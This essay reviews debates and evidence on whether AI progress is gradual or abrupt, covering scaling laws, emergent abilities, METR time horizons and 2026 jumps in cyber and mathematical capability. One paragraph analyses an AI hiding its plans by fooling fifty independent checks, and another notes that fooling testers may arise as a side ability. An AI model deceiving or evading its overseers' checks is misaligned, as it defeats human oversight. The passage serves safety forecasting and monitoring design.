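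Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that one innovation by a small team can sometimes greatly improve a single product, though such advances are rare and most gains come from many small ones. Nations grow much more steadily, because they combine the work of many teams and no one innovation matters much to the total. He argued that a Go program is like a product, while a machine that could do almost every mental task in the economy would be more like a nation. He therefore expected many firms to build such a machine gradually, with a lot of sharing. He asked people who disagreed to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI combine unusually large jumps with unusual breadth.

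In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It became superhuman in three days and was stronger than every earlier version. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that this counted against two of Hanson's claims. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge of a subject to matter more than the design of the learning system, but DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a better player. He had also expected AI to need many specialised components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessors. Yudkowsky added that programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

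Hanson was not persuaded, because one capable system built from one simple tool is little evidence of how complicated broad systems will be. Yudkowsky's evidence does show that human knowledge of a subject need not slow a machine down when the machine can easily practise millions of times. Go has fixed rules, perfect information and a clear winner, so a computer can supply all the practice. Running a company or doing a biology experiment has none of these features. But Hanson's argument also has a gap, because he assumed that a broad ability must consist of many narrow ones, which was the point in dispute.

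In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he still felt that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, and asked whether neural networks had made a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about the future of AI are often philosophical disagreements about the history of technology more than about the machines. That fits this case, since all three accepted the same match results but differed over which earlier technologies were comparable.

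### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts completed most of its inquiry in April 2020, after examining 38 trends in 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

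About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on average. They were still rare in any given year, occurring about once per thousand years of each trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count by Nuño Sempere, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Sempere suggested that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, which would be 8% of the technologies. Grace wrote that the final results had made her think large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

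Several of the ten depend heavily on the choice of measure or trend.

| Event | Reading with a large jump | Reading with a small one or none |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per kilogram: about 7,000 years | Energy per dollar: no clear gain |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message: about 2,000 years | Speed of a message over 1,400 words: slower than a ship |
| *Great Eastern* | Size, on an exponential trend: about 400 years | Size, on a hyperbolic trend: 11 to 13 years |

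Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster every year from 1903, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly far enough to cross it. The record then roughly quadrupled. Someone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, but the crossing record alone gave no warning. An AI that does every step of a job except one might likewise be of little use until it masters that step. This is very close to Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, and it does not require a discontinuity in the underlying abilities.

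Jumps were also much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship (4.6 discontinuities per trend), than in all other measures (0.7 per trend). The *Great Eastern*, for example, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years. This pattern gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are trying to achieve, although Grace listed the effect of effort as a question still to investigate. The pattern is less reassuring about safety, because no company is trying to sell an AI that can fool its testers, so that ability may behave more like a side feature than like the main product.

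Fast progress often continued after a jump. Growth rates changed sharply in fifteen of the 38 trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, developers who see another AI system leap ahead may not have time to catch up.

Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. In December 2014 a careful reader could have known about both, along with Grace's smooth curves, and could reasonably have expected AI to improve steadily, with an occasional gain of several years at once. By the summer of 2016 AlphaGo had made the larger of those gains look more likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* later reached a similar position. It found no convincing argument that a large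 jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but treated the question as open.

This was better evidence for *Concrete Problems* than for the MIRI agenda, but it didn't test MIRI's central argument. People did the research behind all these trends, and pyramids and chess programs didn't help to design their successors. Grace had warned in 2013 that past rates might be a poor guide once machines did the research themselves. A gain of three to six years would also have mattered to a laboratory that needed those years to make its next system safe.

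## Smooth scaling curves and abilities that appear suddenly

AI Impacts could measure how steadily a technology had improved, but had no formula for predicting how good the next machine would be. Deep-learning researchers found such formulas, called scaling laws, between 2017 and 2022. A scaling law predicts a model's average error from its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. A developer can therefore train a few small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before paying for it. This supports the incremental premise, but particular abilities turned out to be much harder to predict than average error.

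### How average error falls

Amodei had found an early case by 2016. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, cite a speech-recognition study in which he and others showed that errors fell as a power of the amount of training data. Hestness and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese company Baidu, checked whether this was general. They trained models for translation, language, images and speech on larger and larger samples, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

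$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta}$$

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the problem, and β is negative. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error. Hestness and colleagues usually measured β at between −0.07 and −0.35, so a doubling removed between 5% and 22% of the error. Many theorists had predicted −0.5 or −1, in which case a doubling would have removed 29% or 50%. Better designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

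Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for similar laws in language models, mostly at OpenAI and with Amodei as a co-author. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. With enough data and training, they found

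$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $N_c$ is a constant. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, which is a fall of about 16%. Suppose the loss was 2.0, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 14%. It falls to 1.68, and the typical probability rises to 19%. Another tenfold increase brings them to 1.41 and 24%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters. The exponents for data and computing power were similarly small, at 0.095 and 0.050, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

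A smooth line can still mislead the people who rely on it. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that someone with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference to a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the amount of data. Their own formula has three terms:

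$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text isn't fully predictable. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, and adding data shrinks only the third, so the loss can't keep falling by 16% for every tenfold increase in size.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Someone extrapolating from the earlier scaling method would have expected this gain to require more computing power.

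### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Kaplan and colleagues compared the improvement in loss to the growth of the economy, which is fairly smooth but doesn't show which inventions produced it. They did not claim that abilities would improve as smoothly as loss.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) examined this contrast. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, including Amodei and Olah, wrote it at Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei had co-founded. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and the full model scored 60%.

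Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's specific abilities to predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. A specific skill affects only a tiny share of the tokens a language model predicts. If one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.000005. So a model can learn to add without a noticeable change in the average loss.

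They concluded that harmful abilities might also appear only in large models, and that studies of harm in smaller models "may not accurately reflect what occurs in larger ones". Amodei and Olah thus qualified the premise of *Concrete Problems* that people can learn about large versions of a problem by studying small ones.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. They adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt.

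| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
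| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how a failure can mislead. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this task, its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design at a larger scale.

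These thresholds can change with a model's design. Wei and colleagues found that training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon found that such training also helped smaller models with a different design.

"Suddenly" also refers here to scale rather than time. The GPT-3 model that got 80% of three-digit sums right used about 13 times as much computing power in training as the one that got 8%. If the largest training runs grow tenfold a year, as OpenAI found they did from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, an increase of that size takes slightly more than a year. The jump would surprise a developer who trained no models in between, though training several would probably show the score climbing.

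### Whether the metric makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

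| Accuracy per step | Chance of ten correct steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 35% | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 692 steps |

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it will usually score zero, and people may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

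Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models improved smoothly with size when they were scored on the number of wrong tokens in each answer instead of on whether the whole answer was correct. Even under the all-or-nothing score, the small models did better than chance when tested on many more questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved one of two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. They also produced an apparently emergent ability in small image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough cut-off for success.

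Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes the narrower claim that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, and accepts that language models may have real ones.

The same arithmetic makes the jump in three-digit addition smaller, but it is still large for two neighbouring models in the series. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, going from 8% to 80% of sums right means going from 43% to 93% of digits right.

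One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that many real tasks require every step to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For such tasks, the harsh metric is the one people care about. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument about long tasks, using the relationship in the last column of the table. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. The calculation is only a rough guide to real models, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

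Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its plans can take the same form. Suppose the AI has to get past fifty independent checks. If it fools each one 90% of the time, it gets past all fifty about once in 200 attempts, but at 99% it does so in 61% of attempts. Someone who counts only complete deceptions would see almost none and then a great many. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection therefore also suggests a practical remedy, which is to measure how often the AI fools a single check. This would give an earlier warning.

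Another reply is that some thresholds remain when researchers change the metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think Schaeffer and colleagues' paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But they pointed out that this didn't explain why the scores rose when they did, or let anyone predict the model size at which they would rise.

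Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. Models of different sizes performed equally well if they had the same loss, training data and design. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. A developer who knows the threshold can use the scaling law to estimate when the next model will cross it, but nobody knows the threshold for a new ability until some model has crossed it.

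### Luck between training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, with models that had learned a general method in one and models that mostly failed in the other. Scores rose steadily with model size for one seed but jumped for another.

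As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even though the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The runs still fell into two clusters when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, which counts against explaining the pattern by scoring alone. They also found a real threshold, a model size below which no run succeeded, but it was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

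They saw something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different random ways and retrained it on news text mixed with exam questions. One group of the resulting models scored near zero on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while another scored 25% or more. When they did the same with a model three times as large, all 80 versions scored around chance or better.

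This matters because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers usually have enough compute to train their largest models only once. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of acquiring some ability at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the one after. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 43% chance of seeing two models without the ability and then one with it. The developer would probably call this a sudden jump, although the probability rose in fairly even steps. Retraining the smaller models several times, which takes comparatively little compute, would give some warning.

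The point in a training run at which an ability appears is partly random too. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

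Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. As the jump happened, several heads learned to select the right tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. So this jump came from a change inside the model, not from the scoring.

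### Forecasting an ability before training

Large training runs are expensive, so developers would like to know beforehand what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 included some sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks on which larger models did worse and tasks where the results were noisy or had no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

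A few months later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported much better results at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted their scores on twelve benchmarks directly from C, the computing power used in training:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The forecasts covered runs with up to 6.7 times more computing power than those used to fit the formula, and were off by about two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. Krajewski and colleagues also mention that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, though performance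 on individual problems didn't always follow the average.

This formula can produce what looks like emergence. Suppose the left-hand side halves with each tenfold increase in computing power. Accuracy could then rise from 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. Most people would see nothing in the first two models and an impressive new ability in the later ones, although all six follow one equation. But a test of ordinary size can't measure 0.01%, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it is visible, which is easier than predicting when it will first appear.

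These two studies probably differ in large part because Krajewski and colleagues controlled their conditions, training all their models in a consistent way and choosing well-known benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys the field and reports that accuracy often follows simple laws under such conditions, but that these laws frequently fail in realistic settings because of noisy metrics, emergent abilities and varied training methods. Post-training, which developers do after the main training run, can bring out hidden abilities and make models with similar computing power perform very differently. A forecast based on the main run can therefore miss abilities that post-training later brings out.

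Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested models that still fail a task by measuring how well they predict each token of an expert's written solution, with extra weight on the more informative tokens. A model that can't find the crucial step alone may still assign it a high probability given the preceding steps. This method had roughly half the error of earlier ones when forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computing power. It could probably help forecast some dangerous abilities, such as a known type of cyberattack, but someone must first supply a good solution.

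Very small models may also be useful. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, showed that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after a lot of tuning. They found no reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, they advised against relying heavily on numerical extrapolation, because small errors compound.

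The most direct forecasts of an ability's first appearance come from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. He trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token. This head is a known building block of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The time when the head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave almost no advance notice.

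Howe then tried to make his own method give false alarms. He built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not acquire the full ability. The warning sign appeared in all ten. A stricter rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. His results apply to small models and to abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand. They are far from showing that researchers can forecast whether a frontier model will learn to deceive its developers.

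### Scale without self-improvement

A hypothesis that Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to Eric Michaud and others could explain how average loss can be smooth even if individual abilities arrive in jumps. Under this hypothesis, predicting text consists of a great many separate subtasks, and larger networks can learn more of them. If networks learn different subtasks at different sizes, the small jumps average out into a smooth curve.

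This would count against the version of the abrupt premise in which a somewhat larger training run turns a harmless system into an overwhelmingly powerful one. Scale alone would do that only if many important abilities arrived together, and the loss curves show no sign of this over many orders of magnitude. But one especially important ability might be enough, such as the ability to do AI research or to fool every check. The loss curve could stay smooth even if such an ability arrived suddenly, because a single skill hardly affects the average.

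The experiments also did not test self-improvement, since people chose the designs and decided how much to spend. A scaling law relates loss to computing power, but has no term for time or for who does the research. Hoffmann and colleagues improved on Kaplan and colleagues' training recipe after two years. An AI that found an improvement of that size every week would make extremely rapid progress, even if the models trained with each recipe followed a power law. To forecast its progress, people would need to know both how quickly it found new recipes and how loss fell under each one.

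The incremental premise holds up better here, because people can learn something about large models from small ones. Developers can measure single steps, repeat small runs with different seeds, and avoid large increases in scale between tests. These methods help only with abilities that somebody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by asking language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, although they thought nobody should use such models for this. The developers of a text model would have had little reason to test for this ability. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

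## Capability trends to 2026 and AI's part in its own development

Scaling laws have no term for time, but someone who needs six months to correct each AI system has to know how much capability the next one will gain in that time. The record of released models could show a steady trend, a change to a faster trend, or a break, meaning a model far above the earlier trend. People can plan around either trend, though a faster one gives them less time. A break would be evidence for the premise that progress is abrupt.

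### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, from a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates for models from 2019 onwards. Skilled people do a set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long each task takes those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

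$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A horizon of twelve hours refers to a person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

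GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled ten or eleven times in six years, or about once every seven months, the figure METR published in March 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. Horizons grow about threefold a year at the older rate and sevenfold at the newer one. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year.

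Claude Opus 4.6 came out just after the update, so it makes a fair test. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of nearly two hours, and Opus 4.6, ten months later, had one of about twelve. The old doubling time of seven months would have predicted between five and six hours, and the new one of 4.3 months about ten. Opus 4.6 was therefore about eight months ahead of the old trend but only one month ahead of the new one. This favours the faster trend over both a continuation of the old trend and a break.

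The measure is least reliable for the most capable models, where a break in the trend would matter most. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that even the larger set contains few tasks the newest models fail. For the longest tasks, METR more often has to estimate how long a person would take. A model that jumped to a horizon of a hundred hours might therefore be hard to distinguish from one that reached thirty hours.

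### Claude Mythos Preview

Time horizons mainly cover software. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives each model an ability c and each benchmark a difficulty d, chosen so that the predicted scores

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c-d)}}$$

match the real ones as closely as possible. The number k describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models took both tests. This index also shows a faster trend from 2024, when the annual gain of the best models nearly doubled. Its points have no natural meaning, so it is easier to express a surprising score in months of progress.

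Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, looked like a break from gradual progress. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a version of the index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. On this version, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend that models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

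A jump of seven months is far too small to report by AI Impacts' standard of ten years, but the trend was steep. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures time horizons for hacking tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, and that by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the longest feasible task becomes almost three times as long in seven months. A defender who needed six months to prepare for the next model, and used the trend to decide when to begin, would have started too late.

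Part of the jump may also come from which versions testers saw. A version of Mythos Preview from partway through its development was very close to GPT-5.5, while the seven-month figure is for the finished model. Anthropic could therefore have seen some of the rise as it happened, even though the public saw it all at once.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break, although Mythos itself was not one after accounting for its size and the time since earlier models. This seems fair, because capabilities can increase smoothly with model size and still jump over time, and people's preparations depend on when those capabilities arrive.

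Mythos Preview was less clearly a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Among 21 notable organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

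### The hardest simulated network

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 of 32 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, an increase of a little over a third.

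AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the numbers.

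| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error made the test somewhat easier than intended. Even so, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

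The jump from no successes to nothing but successes on Zero Energy looks like a break because the scoring is all-or-nothing, the problem Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on finer-grained tests. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, 15% to 30% on medium ones and 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These are large gains for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already a competent hacker, which its zero on Zero Energy didn't show.

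Nobody can say how many months ahead of trend the Zero Energy result was, because the range was new. The result also reveals little about what the Astra models could do against a harder network. The time and cost of each success are more informative than the success rate, because both fell by more than 60% between the two Astra models while the success rate stayed at 100%. The result is a practical worry for the incremental premise, because a test that took five months to build was too easy the first time AISI used it.

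### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics had a far larger jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (also on LessWrong), Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in titles and abstracts. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November.

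The ranking is useful because a count of solved problems can be misleading. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of the problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. For some of them, people had only just rediscovered or checked solutions that were years old.

Mathematicians resolved 177 of Binder's top 300 problems between 1975 and 2025, or about 3.5 a year. Another 95 have been resolved since May 2026, which by AI Impacts' formula is about 27 years of progress in half a year. AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a similar baseline, estimating that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At the pace of the past six months, half of Binder's top 300 would be resolved in eleven months.

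A jump of more than 26 years easily passes AI Impacts' threshold. But the earlier trend describes human mathematicians, so the jump does not show that AI's own ability departed from its previous trend. AI could improve for years without affecting this record, as aeroplanes did before they could cross the Atlantic. AI's progress in mathematics was extremely fast, but there were intermediate stages. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

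The backlog of open problems made the effect larger. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined hundreds of results that OpenAI released on one day in October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. A mathematician can seriously attempt only a few such problems in a career, whereas a company can try thousands at once. Hundreds of solutions therefore arrive together once its model can solve even a tenth of them.

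The breadth of the results is harder to discount. They did not depend on one technique suited to a particular kind of problem. Binder found that AI solved problems at broadly similar rates across the ranking, except in the top ten, where the rate was especially high. Only a fifth of the AI results were explicit counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade.

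Binder also describes the models' mathematical skill as largely a side effect of training that companies pay for because the models are valuable for coding and other commercial work. This fits the pattern of jumps in AI Impacts' historical data and is a reason to expect more surprises in abilities that nobody is trying to sell.

### Surprising forecasters without leaving the trend

People often take their own surprise as evidence of a break in the trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress.

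| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| METR horizon at 80% reliability | 6 hours (Todd) | On track in October 2026 |

Todd attributed many of his errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between that pace and the earlier, slower one, but the faster pace continued. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. If AI had been departing from its trend, correcting his estimate of the trend would not have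 helped much.

Progress in mathematics was more surprising. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He could have used the benchmark trend to predict when AI would master the first kind, but not how far that ability would carry over to the second.

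Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now. The lack of such effects is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction about growth, but it's also what we would expect on Christiano's view if AI is still some way from doing most jobs.

### How much of the research AI does

AI's direct contribution to its own development has been growing. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. The survey predates Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so its figures are probably well below those of late 2026.

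They are also people's opinions of their own speed, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR ran a study with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out no effect. The experiment had become difficult to run because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, so it probably missed some of the work on which AI helped most. The results suggest that within a year AI had gone from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up, but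 they don't reliably show how large the benefit was.

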